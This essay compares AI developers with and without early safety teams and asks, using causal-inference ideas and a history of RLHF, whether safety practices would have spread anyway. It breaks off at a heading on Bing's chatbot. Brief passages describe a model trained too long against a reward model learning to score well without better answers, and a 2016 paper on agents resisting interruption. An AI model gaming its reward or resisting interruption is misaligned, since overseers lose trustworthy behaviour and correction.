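# AI labs without early safety teams as evidence about where safety norms came from

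## The developers being compared

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Over roughly a decade, the companies that build them have developed practices to keep the models from doing harm. Three of those companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, employed researchers on severe AI risk before they had a language model to sell. Meta, Mistral, xAI and the main Chinese developers did not. This difference allows a rough test of where the practices came from. If the labs without early safety teams ended up with the same practices, the teams may not have mattered.

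The practices fall into four groups. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a model towards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example with a weapon or a cyberattack. It usually goes together with a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how. The fourth group is alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Much of it aims to prevent loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct.

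### The early teams

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Dario Amodei joined in 2016 and ran its safety team for about two years before he took charge of research more broadly. Paul Christiano worked there from 2017 to 2021 and led alignment research, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-maker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee the lab's safety and governance work. Most of OpenAI's work, though, went into advancing the state of the art in technical AI research rather than safety, according to an account of the same grant by Good Ventures, the foundation that works alongside Open Philanthropy.

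OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. Soon afterwards it launched its first commercial product, an interface through which other companies could use its models (OpenAI, 2020). The safety team therefore predated the first product by about four years, but it was never separate from the work of building models. When it announced Amodei's departure at the end of that year, OpenAI (2020) credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting the direction of research together with Ilya Sutskever. Some of the people who worried about the models also built them, which will make it harder to identify what the safety team in particular contributed.

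DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. By 2016 it employed technical safety researchers. One of them, Laurent Orseau, published a paper that year with Stuart Armstrong of Oxford on how to stop a learning agent from resisting interruption. DeepMind announced its first large language model, Gopher, at the end of 2021, and Google released its first public chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. Google then merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page now lists technical safety separately from ethics, governance, security and public engagement. It also describes an AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, that deals with extreme risks from very capable future systems.

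Anthropic is a special case because safety was its founding purpose. Anthropic (2021) introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company", and it dates its founding to the beginning of 2021, two years before it released its chatbot Claude. Amodei started it with his sister Daniela, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy, and AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted at least nine other OpenAI employees who went with them. The earlier research Anthropic listed for its staff included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on practical ways learning systems go wrong, and the work on learning from human preferences. Because much of Anthropic's early team came from OpenAI, the three labs with early safety teams are closer to two independent cases.

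### Who counts as safety staff

In this comparison, a developer had an early safety team if it employed staff to research severe or loss-of-control risks before it had a large language-model product. A comparison lab is a developer that had no such team.

This definition is much narrower than the everyday sense of "safety staff". Content moderators decide which posts or outputs break a platform's rules. Responsible-AI staff work mostly on bias, fairness, privacy and transparency in systems already in use. Security staff keep intruders out, and policy staff write usage rules and deal with governments. All of them reduce harm, but their jobs don't usually include working out what a far more capable model might do or how to control it.

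The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the non-profit Future of Life Institute has outside experts grade nine developers, makes a similar distinction in its company survey. The survey counts a team as a technical safety team if it researches subjects such as dangerous-capability evaluation, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or the control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. It then asks companies to separate forward-looking research from immediate product safety, such as filters and defences against prompts meant to make a model break its rules.

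Meta had tens of thousands of people, many of them contractors, working on content moderation and platform security before it released a language model. It also had a responsible-AI group and a large policy department. Counting these people as an early safety team would remove the biggest company from the comparison labs and leave mostly start-ups.

The distinction is not always clear. The Future of Life Institute's survey lists RLHF as an example of immediate product safety, yet Axios credits Christiano, an alignment researcher, with foundational work on it. A technique can begin as alignment research and end as routine product work, so a lab's current job titles are a poor guide to where its methods came from.

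### The comparison labs

**Meta.** The company, then called Facebook, set up its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) in 2013. FAIR released the language model OPT-175B in May 2022 and LLaMA in February 2023, the same month Meta formed a product group for generative AI. In 2025 Meta brought its main model-building work together in Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta became known for open weights, meaning model parameters published so that anyone can run and modify the model. Mark Zuckerberg argued for that approach in 2024, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and the company now releases both open and closed models. In its 2026 survey answer, Meta named a preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team and an AI security team, but gave no headcounts. The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also describes a Director of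 Alignment and Risk, who carries out risk assessments under the Chief AI Officer. Either can require more tests or safeguards before a model is released.

**Mistral.** Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta started Mistral in Paris in April 2023 and published the weights of their first model, Mistral 7B, that September. The company still releases some models openly but now offers some of its stronger ones only through a paid service. It has no publicly known team working on severe risks, and it did not answer the 2026 survey.

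**xAI.** Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's co-founders, set up xAI in March 2023 and announced it in July. Its chatbot Grok became available to paying users of X in November. xAI sells access to its current models and has published the weights of some older ones. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, xAI reported one person in product safety and three "AI Safety Engineer" staff, who worked on forward-looking research as well as filters and jailbreak defences. xAI did not respond to the survey a year later, and the Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" in its 2026 index.

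**DeepSeek.** Liang Wenfeng, who had co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, started DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. It released its first language models that November. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. Unlike most developers, it has also released checkpoints from partway through training, which outside researchers can use to study how a model develops. The company has disclosed nothing about its safety staff.

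**Alibaba.** The Qwen team is part of Alibaba's cloud business, so it developed inside a large, established company with its own security department. Alibaba showed its model Tongyi Qianwen in April 2023 and began publishing Qwen weights that August. Many Qwen models have a permissive licence, others have a research licence, and Alibaba has kept some of the largest closed. The Qwen team and the company-wide security team now share the safety work.

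Researchers from Tsinghua University founded **Zhipu**, now called Z.ai, in 2019, making it the oldest start-up among the comparison labs. It released the weights of GLM-130B in August 2022 and the chatbot ChatGLM in March 2023, and it still publishes the weights of its leading models. When the Future of Life Institute asked about safety teams in 2025, Zhipu answered that the matter was confidential. In 2026 it reported a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff and described all of the centre's work as immediate product safety.

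In the table, "undisclosed" marks a point on which the developer has made no known public statement.

| Developer | Began | First major language model | Release policy | Safety staff before that model | Safety staff in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | GPT-3, 2020 (first sold) | Mostly closed | Safety team from 2016 | Several research teams; size undisclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | Gopher, 2021 | Closed flagships, some open weights | Technical safety researchers by 2016 | Technical safety teams, AGI Safety Council; size undisclosed |
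| Anthropic | 2021 | Claude, 2023 | Closed | Safety research from the start | Several research teams; size undisclosed |
| Meta | 2013 (FAIR) | OPT-175B, 2022; LLaMA, 2023 | Open weights at first, now mixed | Responsible-AI, moderation, security and policy staff; no known severe-risk team | Preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team; AI security team; size undisclosed |
| Mistral | 2023 | Mistral 7B, 2023 | Mixed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
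| xAI | 2023 | Grok-1, 2023 | Closed, with some older weights published | One outside adviser; staff undisclosed | Undisclosed; four people in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | DeepSeek LLM, 2023 | Open weights | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1999 (parent company) | Tongyi Qianwen, 2023 | Mixed | Company security staff; no known severe-risk team | Qwen model-level team and company security team; size undisclosed |
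| Zhipu / Z.ai | 2019 | GLM-130B, 2022 | Mostly open weights | Undisclosed | Safety Center, more than ten technical staff |

### Doubtful classifications

Meta is the hardest lab to classify. Its responsible-AI group was formed around 2018, well before OPT or LLaMA, and mainly studied bias and fairness in the systems that rank posts and deliver ads. In November 2023 Meta broke up the group, moving most of its members to the generative-AI product group and the rest to AI infrastructure. Anyone who counts fairness work as safety research will class Meta with the labs that had early safety teams.

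How much this matters depends on the safety practice. Meta's staff who had spent years working on abusive posts and biased classifiers could have developed tests for harmful text without any influence from the early safety teams at other labs. Meta's classification as a lab without an early safety team looks firmer for loss of control, since it has no publicly known group that worked on the problem before LLaMA. The Future of Life Institute counted no Meta papers relevant to extreme risks for 2023, compared with 13 from Google DeepMind and seven from Anthropic. The count is weak evidence by itself, because it includes only two papers that year from OpenAI, which certainly had a safety team.

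xAI is a difficult case because it had an outside adviser from the safety field, Dan Hendrycks, whom it named when it went public with its plans in July 2023. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had just organised a widely signed statement on the risk of extinction from AI. xAI remains a comparison lab because an adviser is not an employed research team. But it had a direct contact in the safety field before it had a product, and Musk had been worrying in public about AI risk since before OpenAI existed. If xAI went on to adopt a safety practice, that could not be treated as the choice of a company unfamiliar with the arguments for it.

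Where a safety team sits within Alibaba matters, because a model-level team that works alongside Qwen's developers can change how they train a model, whereas a company-wide security department may mostly handle fraud, intrusions and compliance with content rules. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave both Alibaba and Z.ai some credit for having dedicated safety teams. Neither company has shown that such a team existed before its first model, or that it then worked on severe risks. The four Alibaba papers that the Institute counted all date from 2024 or later, which is consistent with a team that formed after the product.

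The blanks in the table are also uncertain because, as the Future of Life Institute concedes, companies control what they disclose. An outsider can hardly tell a lab that does little safety work from one that discloses little of it. Zhipu went from reporting "confidential" to reporting more than ten people in a single year, and it may have hired them in that time or had them all along. DeepSeek and Mistral could also have undisclosed staff of this kind. The evidence is even thinner for 2022 and 2023, when the comparison labs released their first models, because it consists mostly of what the companies chose to announce. The description "no early safety team" is well supported for Meta's work on loss of control, but closer to a presumption for DeepSeek.

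## How the comparison could show influence

### A world without the early teams

In 2025 David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, used the difference between the two sets of labs to defend the early safety movement. Some people blame the movement for helping the leading labs get started and so speeding up AI. They mean Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and the effective altruists who share his concern. Manheim agrees that DeepMind and OpenAI accelerated progress, but he thinks these critics wrongly assume that the industry would have paid attention to safety anyway.

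He illustrated this with a scenario in which nobody takes the risk seriously and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Cloud companies develop language models slowly and sell them as office software. They don't budget for guardrails, because they see misuse as the customer's problem, and they don't train models on human preferences, because the data is expensive. Years later, academics find that such training reduces customer complaints, and vendors start to sell it as "variance control". A few labs also pay for research into why models pursue the wrong objectives, because those models cost them money, but by the time anyone treats safety as urgent, it is probably too late.

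Manheim says that this is a story and that "none of this is evidence". But he defended it in the comments by pointing to a "tremendous difference" he sees between real firms that began with safety concerns and firms that did not. He attributes the difference to founder effects, meaning that a company's early beliefs shape what it does later.

Others imagine the counterfactual differently. One reader of the essay suggested that a companion chatbot company might have developed large language models, some users would have come to harm, and politicians would then have asked what values the models had. The same reader conceded that this was unlikely, given how little anyone had done about Meta's chatbots. In *evalu's shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user evalu expects that people would still have taken up AI safety but would have worked in unproductive directions. The labs might then have had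 safety teams, but less useful ones.

### Gap, spillover and influence

Comparing the real labs can't show which of these stories is right, because all of them had competitors with early safety teams. Let Y(T,S) be a lab's level of some safety practice on a scale from 0 to 10. T is 1 if the lab had an early safety team and 0 if it didn't. S is 1 if other labs had such teams and 0 if none did. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are at Y(1,1). Meta and the other comparison labs, which had no early team, are at Y(0,1). In a world like Manheim's, every lab would be at Y(0,0).

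- Observed gap = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)
- Spillover = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)
- Influence = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)

The influence is the sum of the gap and the spillover, because Y(0,1) cancels when they are added. But nobody observes Y(0,0), so both the spillover and the influence are unknown.

Suppose safety practice scores 8 at the labs with early safety teams and 5 at the comparison labs, and would have scored 2 at both if the early teams had never existed. The teams raised practice at their own labs by six points, but the gap between the two groups is only three because the comparison labs copied some of what the teams did. Now suppose practice would have scored 6 without the teams, and the comparison labs score only 5 because the leading labs' norms provoked a backlash. The gap is still three points, but the teams raised practice at their own labs by only two.

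The table adds two invented cases in which the gap disappears. Its last column gives the average influence over all nine developers, assuming that the three with early teams are at Y(1,1) and the other six at Y(0,1).

| Invented case | Y(1,1) | Y(0,1) | Y(0,0) | Gap | Spillover | Influence at a lab with a team | Average over nine labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial copying | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
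| Backlash | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Complete copying | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Coming anyway | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the backlash case, the three leaders gain two points each and the other six labs lose one each, so the industry as a whole is no better off. With complete copying, the early teams have their largest effect on the industry, but there is no gap between the leaders and the other labs. So if a comparison lab now does what OpenAI does, the early teams may have had a very large effect on the industry or none.

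Economists who evaluate public policies have the same problem. The notation above is a simplified version of the one that Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026) use in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, where the last column of the table would be the "population average policy effect". In *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, Mealli and Viviens (2025) examined a common method that compares how much two groups change after one of them receives a policy. They proved that if the policy may also affect the other group in unknown ways, the method recovers only the effect on the first group minus the spillover on the second, so infinitely many pairs of effects fit any result. Even a positive gap doesn't show that the policy helped, since it could have harmed both groups and harmed the second one more.

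Influence in this sense is also the combined effect of the early teams. Celli and colleagues split the total effect on a treated unit into the effect of its own treatment alone and the extra effect of its neighbours' treatment. If OpenAI would have scored 6 as the only lab with a safety team, then 2 of its 8 points come from DeepMind and Anthropic having safety teams too. The comparison with Meta can't separate these contributions.

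### Interference between labs

The framework behind this notation is the Rubin causal model, named after the statistician Donald Rubin. It defines an effect as the difference between two potential outcomes, such as a person's income at 40 with a university degree and the same person's income without one. Only one of the two happens, so researchers estimate the other from people who made the opposite choice. To do that, they usually assume no interference, meaning that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. David Cox formalised the idea in 1958, and Rubin later built it into his own assumptions. For AI labs, no interference would mean that Y(0,1) equals Y(0,0), in which case the gap would be the influence. Anyone who infers influence directly from the gap assumes this.

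*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) lists social influence among the ordinary sources of interference. AI developers are highly exposed to it because they read each other's papers and hire each other's staff.

*Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* describes two populations, one in which some people get a vaccine and another in which nobody does. Comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people within the first population gives only the direct effect, and misses the protection that unvaccinated people get from having fewer infectious neighbours. To find the total effect, researchers have to compare the vaccinated people with people in the second population. The AI industry is like the first population, and there is no second industry to compare it with.

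Labs copy each other, but that doesn't guarantee that the true influence is at least as large as the gap. Epidemiologists often made the equivalent assumption about COVID-19 vaccines, treating the deaths that vaccination directly prevented among vaccinated people as a lower bound on all the deaths it prevented. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* (Jia, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with a simulated epidemic. The bound was reliable only in the simplest scenario, where vaccine efficacy, transmission and fatality rates all stayed constant. It could fail when transmission or fatality rose over time, because the indirect effects of vaccination could then be harmful.

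Spillovers can have either sign in more ordinary settings too. After a terrorist attack on a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the police guarded certain blocks, and economists later studied the effect on car theft. Thieves may have moved to unguarded blocks nearby, which would make the guards look more effective than they were. Or they may have avoided the whole neighbourhood, which would make the guards look less effective. Something like the move to unguarded blocks could have happened among AI labs. If researchers who worried about severe risks all went to work at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, Meta and xAI had fewer such people to hire. That would be a negative spillover even if nobody disliked safety norms.

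Celli and colleagues, who reanalysed the Buenos Aires case, describe two ways round the problem. One is to identify "clean controls", units that the treatment didn't reach. None of the comparison labs clearly qualifies. Mistral and xAI had founders from the labs with early teams, and even a developer with no such ties could read what those teams published. The other way is to use a treated unit's record from before the treatment to forecast what it would have done without it. But OpenAI and Anthropic had safety researchers almost from the start, so neither has a long earlier record to forecast from.

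### Galton's problem

Anthropologists faced a related difficulty in the 1880s. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Edward Tylor collected the marriage customs of about 350 peoples and counted how often two customs occurred together. For instance, naming a father after his child coincided 22 times with the husband living with his wife's family, where Tylor expected 11 by chance. He hoped to use these "adhesions" to infer causes that operated among all humankind.

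When Tylor presented this work, the statistician Francis Galton raised an objection now known as Galton's problem. As *Parasites and politics* relates it, Galton said that if several peoples got a custom from a common source, their versions are duplicate copies of one original, not separate results of the same cause. Counting each people as new evidence would then exaggerate how much evidence there is.

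Treating related cases as independent can produce many false correlations. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no causal connection but neighbouring nations resembled each other. Ordinary regressions should have found a false relationship about 5 per cent of the time, but they found one in up to 77 per cent of runs when the resemblance was strong. Claessens and colleagues also reanalysed twelve published cross-national correlations. When they accounted for how close the nations were in geography and language, half of the estimates became compatible with no association.

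Suppose that, of nine AI developers, the three with early safety teams score highest on some practice. If the labs were independent and the teams made no difference, this would happen by chance once in 84 times, because there are 84 ways to pick three labs out of nine. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic as one case, because of their shared staff, leaves two cases with early teams out of eight and raises the chance to one in 28. Also counting DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu as one case, because they share a home market and a government, raises it to one in 15. Merging Mistral with Meta, where some of Mistral's founders had worked, raises it to one in ten. These groupings are debatable, but under reasonable choices a pattern that looks striking can be a fairly ordinary coincidence.

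Galton's problem also weakens the opposite argument, that a practice would have emerged anyway. If six comparison labs adopted the practice but five of them took it from the same paper or rival product, their adoption is closer to one confirmation of that argument than to six.

### Influence as time

So far Y has measured how much of a practice a lab has at one moment. For many practices, it is more useful to ask when the lab would have adopted them. Suppose a lab with an early team adopts a practice in 2020, a comparison lab adopts it in 2023, and both would have adopted it in 2026 without any early teams. The adoption lag, the time between the two adoptions, is three years. The teams' influence is six years for the first lab and three for the second. If both labs would have adopted the practice in 2022 without the teams, the lag is still three years, but the influence on the first lab is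 only two years, and the comparison lab adopted the practice a year later than it otherwise would have.

Someone surveying both labs in 2027 would find the practice at each of them in either case. This is one reason why universal adoption today is weak evidence that the early teams were unimportant. It is equally weak evidence that they were important, because other labs might have adopted the practice a few months later without them.

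Manheim's scenario is mostly about delay. Training on human preferences and research into why models pursue the wrong objectives still appear, but late, and companies adopt them to satisfy customers and prevent downtime. So even if a purely commercial industry would have arrived at similar techniques, Manheim could still be right that the early teams mattered.

How much a delay matters depends on what AI systems can do in the meantime. A three-year delay in adopting a good filter for insults means many offensive chatbot answers, while the same delay in testing for help with biological weapons could include the release of the first model that gives such help. The early teams could therefore have had a large effect even if they brought a practice forward by only a few years. If a comparison lab still hasn't adopted a practice, the data give only a minimum length for its delay.

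### What the comparison has to assume

The gap between OpenAI and Meta measures the influence of OpenAI's safety team only if Meta is a fair guide to what OpenAI would have done without that team. Otherwise, part of the gap would exist anyway. Suppose OpenAI scored 8 and Meta scored 5, but OpenAI would have scored 7 without its team because it had more to lose from a scandal or better models to test. The team would then account for only one of the three points in the gap.

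Founders make the comparison harder to interpret. People who were worried about AI set up Anthropic, and that worry could have produced both its safety team and its later practices. If so, a lab with worried founders and no separate safety team might have behaved in much the same way. Manheim's phrase "founder effects" covers both this possibility and the possibility that the team itself shaped the practices, but the two lead to different advice for anyone deciding whether to fund a safety team at an existing company. The labs also differ in size, money and business model, and those differences need to be examined separately.

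The comparison also requires knowing the size of the spillover between labs, or at least its direction. If labs without early safety teams copied the others more than they reacted against them, and the labs were otherwise comparable, the gap would be a minimum for the teams' influence. Knowing how much they copied would allow an estimate of that influence. Neither the direction nor the amount can be worked out from the gap itself, so researchers would have to trace how particular practices moved between labs, for example through papers and staff.

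Finally, the comparison requires that the labs faced equal outside pressure. A developer that faces European regulators, large corporate customers and hostile newspapers may adopt a practice that a developer without them ignores. Comparing only labs under similar pressure would correct for this, but if early safety researchers helped persuade governments to make demands of the labs, it would also remove some of the influence that the comparison is supposed to measure. Whether to correct depends on where the pressure came from in each case.

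### What different adoption patterns would suggest

These assumptions are unlikely to hold fully, and nine labs are too few for statistics to correct much for that. The timing and circumstances of each adoption can still help narrow down Y(0,0). Tylor faced a similar task with customs and crafts. According to an appreciation of him in the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Edward Burnett Tylor*, he was occupied throughout his main book with how much peoples had borrowed and how much they had invented independently.

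Independent invention would be the best evidence that a practice would have arisen without the early safety teams. The ideal case is a comparison lab that developed the practice before the early teams published theirs, or that reached the same end by a visibly different method. The date of invention would also limit how much influence the teams could have had. If a lab with no exposure to them invented a practice in 2023, the teams can't have brought it forward by more than the time between their own adoption and 2023, at least at that lab. But it is very hard to establish that a company had no exposure when its engineers read the same research as everyone else.

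A comparison lab might instead ignore a published method for years and adopt it soon after a rival's product succeeds with it. This suggests that the lab adopted the method for commercial reasons rather than because of the early team's arguments about risk. It also suggests that the method would spread through a purely commercial industry once someone had shown that it helped sell products. But it doesn't establish who would have shown this, or when, if the team that developed the method had never existed. Much of the dispute over RLHF is about this question.

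Labs may also adopt a practice when a deadline arrives, such as publishing a first safety framework just before the date promised to a government. If several labs did this within a few weeks, after doing nothing for a year, it would suggest that outside pressure was the immediate cause. The early teams would still have influenced the other labs indirectly if officials took their requirements from a policy that Anthropic or OpenAI had already written, but not if officials would have demanded much the same thing after any serious accident. What a lab publishes also matters, since a company that only wants to meet a deadline will probably do the minimum.

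The comparison is most informative when a comparison lab doesn't adopt a practice at all. Its score, Y(0,1), is then zero, and since scores can't be negative, Y(0,0) can't be lower. The spillover is therefore zero or negative, so the teams' influence is at most the size of the gap, as long as the labs are otherwise comparable. If there was no backlash and no worried researchers left for the other labs, the gap equals their influence. Commercial incentives and imitation would have failed to produce the practice even with an example to follow, so it is hard to see why they would have produced it without one.

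Non-adoption also has more mundane explanations. A lab whose models are well behind the best may have little reason to test them for dangerous capabilities yet, or it may be testing them without disclosing it.

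## Training on human feedback

All six comparison labs have reported training models on people's judgements of the models' answers, so on this practice they now differ little from the labs with early safety teams. This could mean that they all copied the method from those labs, or that they would have adopted it anyway. Three facts help decide between these explanations: what the method involves, who first made it work, and how long other companies went without using it.

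### How RLHF works

A newly trained language model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because both patterns are common on the web. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example conversations that people have written. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adds three steps.

First, the model gives two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Raters find comparing answers easier than writing a perfect one, and they can recognise a good joke or a polite refusal without being able to define it.

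Next, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores determines a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, there is a 50 per cent chance that a rater prefers A. If A scores two points more than B, the chance is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the raters' choices.

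Finally, the language model answers many new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Early systems mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the model in small steps. For a prompt x and an answer y, the aim is to maximise the average of

r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π₀ is the model before this step, π is the model in training, and β sets how heavily moving away from π₀ is penalized. If π is 20 times as likely as π₀ to give an answer, and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.3 points.

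Without the penalty, the model drifts towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, called the reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The reward model predicts what raters tend to like, which may differ from what is correct, and a model trained against it for too long learns to score well without giving better answers.

In May 2023 researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the raters' choices. The model that best satisfies the formula above gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r/β). Rearranged, r equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. That term cancels when two answers are compared, so developers can replace r with β log(π/π₀) in the first formula. DPO takes much less computing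 power because it needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement-learning loop.

### Origins at OpenAI and DeepMind

Researchers were training machines on human feedback before AI labs had safety teams. In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas, had people train a game-playing agent with approval and disapproval. In June 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Amodei, Legg and Jan Leike, made training on human feedback work with deep neural networks. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one with the better behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

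Christiano gave his reasons for working on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023). He expected people to control advanced AI by judging its actions and training it on those judgements. He also expected simple versions of this to fail, because consequences are hard to judge, and he wanted to move on to methods in which AI systems would help people judge. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to had no interest in these harder problems, because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He meant RLHF to convince them that it was practical.

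Researchers next turned to language models, but a prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, and his group refined the method on summaries until it seemed ready for production. Another team then applied it to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT, published by OpenAI in January 2022. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

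Safety researchers took nearly five years to get from the backflip to a product, at a time when many of their colleagues doubted the method. This is good evidence that they were early, but weaker evidence that nobody else would have followed. By 2022 outsiders could see the method's commercial value, and *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a note written soon after the release, recommended the work even to "purely capabilities focused folks".

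The safety team may also have affected how soon models worth tuning existed. Amodei has said that his team scaled up language models partly because the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. But Christiano points out that Google researchers invented the transformer, which these models are built on, and that Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training it to predict text had nothing to do with alignment.

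### Would somebody else have done it?

Christiano was answering people in the safety field who thought RLHF research had done harm by making AI more profitable. He argued that the method was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", and that others were increasingly certain to develop it as it became more important. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and in his view RLHF was almost the only thing that separated it from GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he blamed most of that on RLHF. In this debate, a large influence counted against the safety researchers, whereas Manheim counts it in their favor.

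Habryka argued that the work hadn't been inevitable because, apart from Anthropic, no other capabilities-focused lab had built an RLHF pipeline between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the interval at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, from May 2020 to November 2022, which strengthens his argument. DeepMind did use RLHF for Sparrow, a research chatbot that it described in September 2022. But Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that were "not directly downstream" of Christiano's involvement. DeepMind had helped to invent the method and had since hired Irving, so Sparrow doesn't meet that standard either.

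Few companies had a model good enough to be worth tuning, and until InstructGPT they had little reason to think that tuning on preferences would be worthwhile, so their not doing it earlier proves little. That leaves the ten months between InstructGPT and ChatGPT, when a purely commercial lab could have seen the result and ignored it. Meta and Zhipu did so, releasing OPT-175B and GLM-130B without RLHF. These are real cases of non-adoption, but the period was short and both models were research releases rather than products.

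Christiano answered that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". His example was John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, and Christiano thought he would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman himself cared about safety. Schulman's later career supports Habryka's objection. In 2024 he left OpenAI for Anthropic, saying he wanted to focus more on alignment. He had also worked for years in the same building as the people who developed RLHF. He is a poor stand-in for an engineer at a company with no safety researchers, but Christiano's broader point, that reinforcement-learning specialists would try their tools on language models, doesn't depend on him.

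### Cruder substitutes

Christiano also thought that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example dialogues. He credited its success to the free chat interface and to how little the public knew about the progress since GPT-3. The nearest thing to a test of this view is a comparison of two models that OpenAI offered to developers in 2022, which the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* discuss at length. For text-davinci-002, OpenAI had people rate the model's answers and then trained it to imitate the best ones. For text-davinci-003, it used PPO against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was better by a real but modest amount.

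Comparing the two models provides only weak evidence. Commenters noted that their underlying data may also have differed, and one user found the newer generation much better at dialogue. Both methods also use human ratings. If text-davinci-002 was the crude substitute, then the reinforcement learning was replaceable, but someone still had to think of paying people to rate answers.

Meta ran a cleaner experiment a few months later. LIMA (May 2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference data. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than text-davinci-003's in 65 per cent of comparisons. This supports Christiano on quality but less on restraint, since the model gave unsafe answers to four of ten prompts with malicious intent. A commenter under Christiano's post had guessed that RLHF might help only modestly with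 producing good responses and more with avoiding bad ones, which a company that fears a scandal cares a great deal about.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano rejected the first claim, because "doing things sooner and in a different way matters" and is the main kind of effect that anything has in science and engineering. His position is closer to Habryka's than the tone of the exchange suggests, since both can accept that RLHF would have arrived eventually, and they differ over how much later.

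Neither of them estimated that delay. Their figures were for AI progress as a whole. Christiano put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks, and Habryka put it at eight to sixteen. Christiano said only that RLHF would have been done "later when it mattered". He may have meant when chatbots became a business, which a chatbot trained on example dialogues could perhaps have created by 2023. In that case, commercial labs would have started serious work on RLHF around the time they actually copied it, but they would have had to work out the method themselves. That took the safety researchers years, although better models and bigger budgets would have shortened the job. A delay of one to three years seems plausible on these assumptions, and the exchange doesn't rule out a longer one.

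### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

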